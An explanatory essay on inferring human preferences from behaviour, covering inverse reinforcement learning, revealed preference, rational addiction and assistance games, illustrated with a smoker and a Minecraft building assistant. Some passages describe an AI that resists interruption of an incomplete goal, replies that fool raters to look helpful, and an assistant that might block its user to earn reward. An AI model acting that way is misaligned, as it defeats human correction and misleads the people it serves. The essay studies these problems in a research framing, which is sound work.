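# Inferring Human Preferences from Behaviour: Why It Is Proposed as a Central Problem for AI Assistants

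## What it means to infer preferences from behaviour

Preference inference is working out what a person wants from evidence about them, most often their behaviour. Recommender systems, household robots and software agents that act on someone's behalf all depend on some version of it. One difficulty is that people do things they wish they did not. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model of this person's past behaviour could predict their next cigarette purchase very well and still miss what they value. An assistant that relied on that model would keep supplying them with cigarettes.

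### Wants, choices and the step between them

A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them. The smoker seems to have two rankings. One, at the shop counter, puts a cigarette above no cigarette, and the other, on a calm evening at home, puts a life without smoking above a life with it. People disagree about which of a person's rankings should count, and much of the disagreement about AI assistants depends on this question. To do mathematics with preferences, researchers replace the ranking with a *reward function*, a numerical score for each situation or action. Economists call this kind of score utility. Unlike a ranking, a score also shows how much better one outcome is than another.

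A *policy* is a full description of what someone does in each situation. The smoker's policy might include a cigarette after every meal and none on aeroplanes. The *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns what a person wants (the reward function) into what the person does (the policy). An ideal planner would find the best action every time, but people forget things, act on false beliefs and give in to temptation. An observer sees only the policy, and usually only part of it, so any conclusion about the reward function depends on an assumption about the planner, and vice versa.

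Evidence about preferences comes in several kinds. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses, so a smoker's revealed preference is for cigarettes. A *stated preference* is one that the person reports in words, ratings or survey answers, as when the smoker tells a doctor "I want to stop". A *reflective preference* is what the person endorses on consideration rather than on impulse. Stated and reflective preferences often agree, but the smoker may be telling the doctor what the doctor would like to hear. Online platforms mostly record *engagement*, meaning measured use such as clicks, likes and time spent. Treating engagement as preference is already an inference, because a person who spends an hour scrolling may enjoy it or regret it.

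### Inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, starts from a known reward function and finds a high-scoring policy by trial and error. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that chess suits this method because the reward is clear: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from a record of the situations a person was in and the actions they took, together with some knowledge of how actions change the situation, and infers a reward function that would explain the record.

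The work begins with a model of choice, which is to say an assumption about the planner. The usual one is *Boltzmann-rational choice*, which machine-learning researchers also call the softmax rule and economists the multinomial logit:

P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected utility of the action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". An action's probability is the right-hand side for that action divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all available actions. The expected utility of an action is its immediate score plus the average score of whatever is likely to follow, including the person's own later choices. The number α sets the amount of noise. At α = 0 the person picks at random, and as α grows the person comes closer to picking the best option every time. In between, the odds of picking one option over another grow exponentially with the gap in their utilities, so the person chooses consistently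 when the gap is large and almost at random when it is small. Adding ten points to every option doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on these gaps.

The observer then considers a set of candidate reward functions. For each candidate, the observer calculates how probable each recorded action would be if that candidate were the true reward function, and multiplies these probabilities together. The higher the product, the better the candidate explains the recorded actions.

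The last step is to apply Bayes' rule. The observer multiplies each candidate's score by its prior probability, meaning how plausible the candidate seemed before any evidence, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives a probability for every candidate, so an assistant can act on its best guess and still keep track of how uncertain that guess is.

With two candidate reward functions, one can do all this on paper. Real problems have infinitely many, so Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, had a computer draw random samples from the range of plausible reward functions, as Rawat and Rust recount. Evans and colleagues laid a grid over the unknown quantities and had the computer check every point on it. Most of the computation goes into planning, because for each candidate the computer has to work out what a person with those preferences would do.

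### A worked example

Suppose a person keeps crisps and fruit in the kitchen, and over five evenings takes crisps four times and fruit once. Consider two hypotheses that start out equally probable. Under "prefers crisps", crisps have utility 1 and fruit has utility 0, and "prefers fruit" reverses these values. Let α = 1. One evening's snack does not affect the next, so the expected utility of a snack is its utility.

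Under either hypothesis, the favoured snack has a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73, and the other has 0.27. If the person prefers crisps, the probability of this particular run of evenings is 0.73 to the fourth power times 0.27, or about 0.077. If the person prefers fruit, it is 0.27 to the fourth power times 0.73, or about 0.0038. The ratio between them is e³, because each crisps evening multiplies the odds for "prefers crisps" by e and each fruit evening divides them by e. This gives odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%, that the person prefers crisps.

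The 95% holds only if the choice model is right, though some errors in the model change the probability without changing the conclusion that the person more likely prefers crisps. If the person's choices are noisier than the observer assumed, with α = 0.5, the odds fall to about 4.5 to 1 and the probability to 82%. If they are less noisy, with α = 2, the probability rises above 99%.

A mistake about the planner itself can do far more harm. A third hypothesis is that the person prefers fruit, with utility 1 for fruit and 0 for crisps, but an open bag on the counter adds 2 points to crisps at the moment of choice, for reasons unrelated to what the person values. Crisps then enter the formula with 2 points against fruit's 1. This is the same gap as under "prefers crisps", so the probability of taking crisps is also the same, 0.73. If all three hypotheses start out equal, "prefers crisps" drops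 from 95% to about 49%, the tempted fruit-lover also gets about 49%, and the plain fruit-lover gets 2%. Another hundred evenings of the same kind would not separate the two leading hypotheses, because any record of choices is equally likely under both, even though they differ on whether the person would be grateful to have the bag moved.

Evans gave another example in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with Davey (2018). Someone has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a last-minute invitation to a party. The choice may reflect a bias, or the person may value living for the moment. Evans doubted that a machine using only IRL could tell which.

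### Where the idea came from

Several fields arrived at the inverse problem separately. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a given rule for steering a linear system is optimal for some objective. Economists met the problem when studying consumers and workers. In 1973, Daniel McFadden treated the appeal of each option as the sum of a part the analyst can model and a random part the analyst cannot see. In 1987, John Rust extended the approach to sequences of decisions in which people look ahead. These economists wanted to estimate utilities so that they could predict behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish car buyers want under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed what the same buyers would do under lower rates that Denmark had never tried.

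Economists also use the Boltzmann formula for choice, but they assume that an odd choice has a reason the person can see and the analyst cannot. Much work on IRL instead treats the policy itself as random, and Ramachandran and Amir treated the randomness as error. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the standard economic model and the leading IRL model give identical probabilities to every sequence of actions when their noise is set to the same scale. The one fruit evening therefore gets the same probability whether we attribute it to random variation or to a guest having brought ripe peaches.

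Cognitive scientists have proposed that people do something like this in their heads. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, pausing at various points to ask which goal the dot was heading for. While the path was the shortest way to two of the goals, the volunteers rated those two about equally. A single step towards one of them was enough for the volunteers to choose between them. When the experimenters put a gap in the wall and the dot walked round the wall anyway, the volunteers soon lowered their ratings for the goal that the gap would have made quicker to reach. They were drawing conclusions from an option the dot had not taken. A computer model that assumes roughly efficient planning, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the path, closely matched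 these judgements. The result supports inverse planning as an account of how people infer goals. But the mazes were very simple and the dot's movements did not represent bad habits, so it leaves open how well the account handles actions that people regret. People seem to start reading behaviour this way early in life. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of six to twelve months expected even moving shapes to take the efficient way to a goal.

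Russell (1998) brought the question into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms under the name inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising, and to let a machine acquire a skill from someone who already has it. They also found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy, which the method has had ever since. For example, a function that scores everything at zero makes any behaviour optimal. They therefore chose the reward function that most separates the observed policy from its alternatives, which is a sensible rule of thumb but does not guarantee finding what the person wants. Later researchers preferred methods that tolerate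 noise. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied one to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back from the training data.

### Why it matters for machines that help people

Robot designers need to infer preferences because they often cannot write down the reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as their example. A good driver trades off many things at once, and few drivers could say exactly how much weight they give each one. Simplifying the reward function tends to produce noticeably different behaviour. In one study that Rawat and Rust cite, racing programs rewarded only for lap time matched human speed but handled the controls in a fundamentally different way.

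Copying people's actions directly would be simpler, and for some tasks it is enough, but it would also reproduce a novice driver's mistakes and the smoker's cigarette purchases. A reward function is also easier to reuse in new situations. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used recorded trips to infer how travellers weigh factors such as time, distance and road type, on a network of some 200 million road segments. Once each segment has a score, ordinary route-finding software can use the scores for any destination, whereas a learned policy would have to take each destination into account separately. The share of recommended routes that exactly matched the trip taken rose by 15.9% for drivers and 24.1% for riders of two-wheelers, relative to the earlier method. This is strong evidence that IRL works at scale, although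 the measure of success is agreement with what travellers did. That measure is probably fair for routes, because people seldom regret a route the way a smoker regrets a cigarette.

Recommender systems learn from behaviour that does not always reflect what users want. Social networks use past behaviour to choose which stories, advertisements and potential contacts to show, but that behaviour includes habits that some users would like to break, as well as exploration. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. Most of that viewer's early choices are experiments, and a system that treats them as settled preferences will misjudge the viewer's taste. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the problem to grow as personal AI assistants take on tasks that their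 users have not yet mastered.

The stakes are higher with personal agents because they act. The smoker can ignore a recommender's advertisement, but an agent with a standing instruction to keep the house stocked may order cigarettes before the smoker has second thoughts. Evans and colleagues argue that people will delegate such decisions only if they can count on the agent to act on their values. But the agent will often have much more evidence of their behaviour than of their considered opinions.

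Researchers have proposed four main responses to this. Some would trust people's choices, because people know their own lives better than any designer does. Others would have the assistant learn a person's goal by watching their behaviour, while remaining uncertain about whether it has the goal right. A third group would include known human errors, such as hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to favour immediate rewards), in their model of how people plan, and use it to infer what people want despite those errors. A fourth would look beyond behaviour to what people say they want and what they endorse after time to think.

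## The case for taking people's choices at face value

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) note in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that for more than half a century, economists have mostly judged whether a change makes someone better off by what that person would choose. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives several reasons for deferring to choice. Choices may be good proxies for well-being. A general policy of deference may lead to better government, even if some individual choices turn out badly. And one can hold that a person's choice deserves respect in itself, whatever its effect on their well-being.

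Choices have an advantage over words as evidence of what people want, because choosing usually means giving something up. A smoker can tell a doctor "I want to stop" without giving up anything, but buying a packet of cigarettes takes money that could have bought something else. Few people would keep spending money just to give a false impression. Choices also accumulate without anyone having to ask for them, and they reflect things only the chooser knows, such as how much a cigarette helps on a bad day. The argument is weaker for online engagement, because a click takes almost no effort and a person may not notice an hour of scrolling go by.

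If people's choices are not taken at face value, somebody else has to decide which ones count. If an assistant refused to order cigarettes for an adult, its designer's judgement would replace the customer's, and the designer could use the same power to overrule a preference for boxing or for a strict religion. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises the practice of treating odd choices as mistakes and then reconstructing what a rational agent inside the person would have wanted.

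Bernheim shows how hard it can be to reconstruct the objective behind a choice. Someone who splits a cash prize evenly with a partner to avoid feeling guilty might be happier if another person imposed a split that gave them everything. But if we offered them the option of having that split imposed, they would be responsible for taking it, so the guilt would return and they might turn it down. Their choices would look the same whether or not they would be happier with the whole prize. Bernheim proposes that we stop searching for the objective behind the choice and define welfare by the choice itself.

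### When choices fit a ranking

Deferring to someone's choices is straightforward only if the choices are consistent. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) sets out the exact condition for this in revealed preference theory. A shopper who buys basket A when basket B costs no more reveals a preference for A over B. If B costs strictly less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought B and something extra. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out any chain of revealed preferences that leads from a basket back to itself and includes a strict preference.

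Suppose a piece of fruit costs £1 and a packet of crisps £2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. Two shoppers each spend £16 the first week and £12 the second.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 basket | 8 fruit, 4 crisps | 2 fruit, 7 crisps |
| Week 2 basket | 3 fruit, 6 crisps | 5 fruit, 2 crisps |
| Week 2 basket at week 1 prices | £15 | £9 |
| Week 1 basket at week 2 prices | £20 | £11 |

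Ana passes the test because her two purchases are consistent. In week 1 she could have bought her later basket for £15 and didn't, so she prefers the first one. In week 2 the first basket would have cost £20, which was more than she spent, so buying the second doesn't contradict that preference. One utility function that explains both purchases is the number of pieces of fruit multiplied by the number of packets of crisps. It gives the first basket 32 and the second 18, and each was the highest score she could afford that week.

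No utility function on which more is better fits Ben's choices. Each week he could have bought the other week's basket for less but didn't, so the function would have to rank each basket above the other.

Passing the test is also enough to guarantee that a utility function exists, which is the surprising part. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that whenever a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous utility function on which more is better explains all of them. The proof turns on finding a utility number u and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

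uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at the prices of t)

Here λₜ acts as the value of an extra pound at purchase t. A computer can check whether such numbers exist by solving a routine linear programming problem.

The requirement that more is better matters because, without it, a person indifferent to everything would fit any record, just as a reward function of zero makes any behaviour optimal in IRL. GARP also tests only for consistency. A smoker who buys a packet every day, and cuts back a little when the price rises, can easily pass the test, and the resulting utility function gives cigarettes a high value.

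### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, go further and argue that even strong addictions usually come from foresight and stable preferences. In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends partly on a stock that past use has built up:

change in S = c − δS

Here c is current use, S is the stock, and δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. With a harmful good such as cigarettes, a larger stock lowers the person's utility and earnings, but it can also make the next cigarette worth more compared with going without. The person foresees both effects and takes the later harm into account when deciding whether to smoke now.

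Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if using more now leads that person to use more later. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × G > H

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, G is how much a larger stock raises the value of one more cigarette, and H is how steeply the harm mounts as the stock grows. People who care less about the future are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

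A two-day example shows why a person with full foresight might still start smoking. For someone who did not smoke on the first day, the second day is worth 3 points without a cigarette and 2 with one. For someone who did smoke, it is worth −2 without and 0 with. Smoking on the first day therefore lowers the second day's value by 3 points and makes the person want another cigarette. If the first day is so stressful that a cigarette then is worth 4 points, the person will smoke on both days, for a total of 4 points instead of 3.

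On the second day this smoker is worse off than an abstainer, but would be even worse off if somebody took the cigarettes away. Becker and Murphy give a similar reply to critics who say that rational addicts ought to be happy. They point out that people often take up a drug because of a divorce or a death, and would be even unhappier without it.

Their best evidence comes from smoking. They cite an estimate that the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34% after 11 years. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, although the illnesses it causes were decades away for them. These figures are strong evidence against the idea that smokers ignore the future. They are much weaker evidence that smokers follow a consistent plan, because someone who worries about cancer but still gives in most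 evenings would also respond to the news.

Becker and Murphy also mention people who join Alcoholics Anonymous or take a course to quit smoking. Rival theories treat these steps as one side of a divided person trying to restrain the other. In the rational model, the later self carries out the earlier plan, so there is nothing to restrain. A rational smoker might still pay for a course that made quitting less unpleasant.

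The theory became a standard tool for economists who study addiction. Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, notes that it implies addictive goods need no more government attention than other goods. By the same reasoning, an assistant would serve the smoker well by keeping them supplied.

### Setting aside choices made in error

Bernheim and Rangel keep choice as the standard of welfare but drop the assumption that choices always agree. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, meaning features of the situation that may sway a choice but should not affect how an outsider evaluates the result. Examples are the time of the decision and which option is the default. They then define a ranking, P\*:

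x P\* y if the person never chooses y, under any condition that counts, when x is available

A person might take fruit when the crisps are in the cupboard, take crisps when the bag is open on the counter, and never take liver when either is available. P\* ranks fruit and crisps above liver but does not rank them against each other.

This ranking may leave some pairs of options unranked, but it never forms a loop. Suppose a person had a P\* b, b P\* c and c P\* a. Offered all three at once, the person could not choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But a person always ends up with some option, since taking nothing counts as one, so the loop is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can rank more pairs without overruling some choice that counts.

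Deciding which choices to count is therefore important. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices made by people who misunderstood their options. Many American visitors to Britain have been killed or injured because they looked only to the left before stepping into the road, although they knew that traffic came from the right. No one concludes that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel disregard the choice to step out and rely on the choices the same pedestrians make when they are paying attention. They attribute the mistake to the person's beliefs about the options and do not question the person's aims.

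They extend the argument to addiction. Citing neuroscience, they say that repeated use of an addictive drug disrupts a brain system that predicts rewards, so the system malfunctions when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard a choice to smoke made at the sight of a lighter and give weight to plans made away from such cues.

To judge whether a choice is suspect, one would need to know what the person noticed and believed, and perhaps how their brain was working. No record of choices contains this information. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that simpler evidence will often do, such as the person's own statement that they overlooked something, or a quick test of what they knew. For people with severe dementia, whose choices may nearly all be suspect, they would substitute the choices of similar people with sound judgement. This allows some paternalism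 but limits it, because the standard is still what somebody would choose.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, reply that deciding which conditions to exclude takes value judgements that preferences cannot supply. This objection has little force for the pedestrian, who was wrong about a plain fact, but more for the smoker. Smokers make a factual error if a craving leads them to expect more pleasure from a cigarette than they get, but neuroscience alone cannot show that they are mistaken if they know exactly how good it will be and want it anyway. Edelman and colleagues also respond to the worry about paternalism by arguing that companies have learned to exploit people in the name of serving their preferences, and that a rule of respecting every choice would protect the results of that manipulation.

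### What people would have to be paid to quit

People who take choices at face value can point to how much users value services they supposedly regret using. One measure of this value is *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Since social media is free, researchers usually estimate its surplus by finding out how much they would have to pay people to give it up.

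Real payments make the answers more credible. In one common kind of auction, each bidder names the smallest sum they would accept to close an account. The lowest bidders win, and each receives the amount of the lowest losing bid. Asking for more than one's true figure cannot raise the payment and may lose a good deal. Tufts Now's *Cost to Walk Away from Facebook for a Year?* (2018) describes a series of auctions in which researchers paid people to close their Facebook accounts for periods from a day to a year. Users wanted more than $1,000 on average for a full year. Interaksyon's *Would you pay to quit TikTok and Instagram?* (2025) mentions a 2019 estimate for Facebook of $40 to $50 a month, which is roughly half as much over a year.

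In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that a single platform produces a surplus of $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in the United States. They estimate that self-control problems cost all American social media users about $20.3 billion a year, even though they attribute about a third of use to such problems. If these figures are roughly right, users keep most of the value despite the overuse, and an assistant that simply blocked the apps would do more harm than good.

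However, these sums measure how much people would have to be paid to stop, given the habits they already have. The two-day smoker above would also demand payment to go without on the second day, despite being worse off than someone who never started. People in the auctions also price their own accounts knowing that their friends will keep theirs, so part of the price may be compensation for being left out. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) cites three studies that cast serious doubt on whether using social media makes people happy. A defender of choice can answer that people want things besides happiness, such as keeping up with the news, but then a large surplus is not evidence that social media makes users feel better.

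### Choosing for today and choosing for tomorrow

The main objection is that a person's choice for a given day can change when that day comes. A smoker chooses on Sunday evening not to smoke on Monday, then chooses on Monday to buy a packet. Bernheim and Rangel describe how some people defend the Sunday choice because it is made at a distance from temptation, while others defend the Monday choice because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. They conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

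Asking the smoker which choice should count does not help much. An answer given on Sunday is another choice made at a distance, so it cannot show that people judge better at a distance. Asking which answers to trust raises the same problem.

A follower of Becker and Murphy might say that a smoker who resolves on Sunday to quit, then smokes on Monday, has sensibly revised the plan in response to something unexpected, such as a bad day at work. That may explain an occasional lapse, but it does not explain someone who makes the same resolution every Sunday and breaks it every Monday, since a person with foresight would have learned to anticipate what happens on Mondays.

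Bernheim and Rangel's first reply is to accept the conflict and leave the two options unranked. This is honest, but it gives an assistant no guidance on the habits that people regret. More options can also go unranked over longer periods. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if a person is even slightly impatient from one day to the next, the criterion may work for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

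They also consider counting only decisions that settle a whole plan at once, reasoning that these express a single point of view. They prove that, in a standard model of present bias, the best lifetime spending plan is then the one the person would pick at the start. Later selves' preferences cannot override that plan, because nobody can choose their own past, so no choice could show that a later self would have wanted a different one. This supports the Sunday plan, but only if Sunday counts as the start. If an assistant first meets the smoker at the shop counter on Monday, the start is Monday, and the result supports the plan the smoker would pick then.

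Another possibility is to follow whichever choice is more common, but that depends on what one counts. The smoker can look ahead to a given Monday from any earlier day but faces it in the moment only once, so counting points of view favours the plan. Counting actual decisions may favour the cigarette, because the smoker buys every day and plans much less often. A system that learns from purchase records counts decisions, because the records include every packet bought but not the plans made on Sunday evenings.

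## The case for assistants that learn a person's goal by watching and stay uncertain

An assistant that learned only from the smoker's purchases would soon conclude that the smoker wants cigarettes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues want assistants to be slower to reach such conclusions. Their argument starts from the fact that people can seldom write down a goal in full, a difficulty that Abbeel and Ng illustrated with driving. A machine with an incomplete goal will pursue it as if it were complete, and if a person tries to stop the machine, its objective gives it no reason to welcome the interruption.

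Russell and colleagues propose that the machine treat the person's goal as unknown, learn about it from what the person does, and account for its remaining doubt when it acts. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which criticises the approach, grants that it produces systems that defer to human correction instead of optimising a fixed target. Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the approach could form the core of a way to control machines far more capable than people.

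Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, on related grounds. People rate a model's replies, and further training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Raters can be fooled, so the training may reward a reply that only looks helpful. The training also scores replies one at a time, so it does little to encourage a question whose benefit would come two replies later.

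### The assistance game

The formal version of the proposal is the assistance game, a cooperative game between a human, H, and an assistant, R. It has these parts:

- a set of states s that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each player, written aᴴ and aᴿ;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- reward parameters θ, which describe the goal and which only the human sees;
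- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which gives both players the same score;
- a starting distribution, which says how likely each combination of first state and θ is;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The human's policy πᴴ can depend on θ. The assistant's policy πᴿ can depend only on the history of states and actions so far. Both players try to make the same quantity as large as possible:

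J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)

Fern and colleagues described such games in 2014, as did Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary IRL, the observer studies a record of someone doing their own tasks. In these games, the person is also a player and can respond to what the assistant does. The assistant scores well only if the person's actual goal is met, so it gains nothing by tricking the person into approving.

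### Why doubt makes an assistant wait, ask and accept correction

Suppose an agent that does a household's weekly shop estimates a 70% chance that its customer wants cigarettes and a 30% chance that the customer has quit. A packet is worth 10 points if the customer wants it and −15 if the customer has quit. Asking takes off 1 point for bothering the customer, and cancelling an order takes off 2.

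| What the agent does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Leaves cigarettes off the order | 0 |
| Orders them, with no way to cancel | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 |
| Asks first | 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 |
| Orders them and lets the customer cancel | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 |

The agent scores 3.9 points more with a working cancel button than without one, because the customer knows something the agent does not and the agent is scored on what the customer wants. It therefore has no reason to hide the button. Waiting can raise the score for the same reason. If the customer is going to write a shopping list tonight anyway, delaying the order does little harm and may show the agent what the customer wants.

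A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. Asking can prevent a 15-point mistake, so it is worth 1 point of bother when the chance of that mistake is above 1 in 15. If the agent is more than about 93% sure that the customer wants cigarettes, it should order without asking.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into assistants that run on language models. Their assistant keeps a weighted list of what the user might mean. It predicts how a user with each intent would answer a question, estimates how much better it could act with those answers, and subtracts a penalty for asking and answering. It asks only if doing so then comes out better than acting immediately. Many earlier systems kept asking until their uncertainty fell below some threshold, even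 when the remaining uncertainty made no difference to the task.

In a test on household tasks, the new assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked scored about 6 points lower than the new one. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the new assistant often worked out that asking would gain nothing, as in the last row of the table. A language model played the users, though, so these results show that the reasoning works on users who know what they want and report it when asked, and real customers may be vaguer.

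### Why people who know they are watched act to teach

Someone who knows that an assistant is drawing conclusions from their actions has a reason to choose actions that are easy to interpret. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show how much this can matter, using an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants either a low shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

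Say the robot starts out 20% sure of the low shape, and the person, who does want the low shape, puts a block at the side. An ordinary IRL robot assumes that people act as they would if they were working alone. A solitary builder of the low shape has to place a block at the side, while a solitary builder of the tall shape could start with either block and would choose the side half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the low shape rises to

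0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and spoils the job. Starting on top wouldn't have helped the person either, because that block isn't part of the low shape. If the robot initially gives the low shape less than a one-third chance, the person has no way to get it. Assuming that people are perfectly rational doesn't help the robot, since a perfectly rational person building the tall shape might also start at the side.

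Now suppose the person takes the robot's reasoning into account. Someone who wants the tall shape is better off placing the first block on top, which removes all doubt and adds no work, because a block has to go there eventually. So a first block at the side can only mean that the person wants the low shape. A robot that expects people to reason this way goes from 20% to certainty after a single block. Researchers call such a person *pedagogic* and such a robot *pragmatic*.

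Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the person. Computing the solution is then about as easy as planning for a goal the robot already knows. Their proof assumes that people choose almost perfectly, and they checked the result by computation, without human participants.

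The robot's advantage depends on whether the person really is teaching. With the same 20% starting belief, and assuming that it is accurate, the pairs would build the wrong shape this often:

| | Person builds as if alone | Person acts to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects a person who builds as if alone | 20% | 20% |
| Robot expects a person who teaches | 40% | 0% |

A pragmatic robot does worst with someone who casually starts the tall shape at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this worry, but answer that the pragmatic robot at least responds to the person, who can always get either shape by learning which block to place first. That is a good answer for a tool someone uses every day, but it is weak for an assistant that people start using without instructions.

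### How hard the game is to solve

Few real tasks let a person signal every possible goal without some loss. In general, the assistant has to plan for every belief it might later hold about θ, which can be done exactly only for small problems.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) examines how well two players can learn to cooperate over many short rounds. In each round, the person sees the current preference, θ, and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With only ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies, far too many to try.

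The problem is manageable because it has diminishing returns. If the assistant always responds to a given action in the same way, the person's actions work like buttons on a machine, and each day the person presses whichever button suits that day's preference. A useful new button adds less to a machine that already has many. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and fast methods for such problems guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

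Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure failure by

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward earned)

They give learning methods for both players under which regret grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, falling tenfold over 10,000 rounds if we ignore constants and logarithms. If the players agree beforehand on a code linking sequences of human actions to assistant policies, regret grows only as √T, and the average shortfall falls a hundredfold over the same number of rounds.

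They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, fast randomised methods would exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists think have none. The limit applies to the hardest cases, so an assistant may do much better than 63% on an ordinary task.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the person, who has to compute a good joint plan from all past preferences in every round, play their half of it, and change plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant also has to see the reward at the end of each round. A household agent could see that its customer smoked the cigarettes, but it is harder to observe whether the customer was glad the next morning to have smoked them.

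### Building houses in Minecraft

Since people do not follow such an algorithm, a practical assistant has to learn how they actually behave. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant tries to help. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block, counting air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

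The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that adjusts a policy by trial and error without explicitly modelling what will happen next. PPO easily learns to build a house when it has the plan, but without the plan it was almost useless, even after careful tuning. The figures below come from 1,000 games with a simulated person, on houses the assistant had not seen in training.

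| Assistant | House completed | Person's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the reward was too noisy. The reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the next block is sometimes wrong. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

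AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search ahead because it is given the rules and what counts as winning. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't observe. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts four things from the history of the game: which actions look promising for the assistant, how much reward is still to come, what the person will do next, and which type of block belongs at each place in the finished house.

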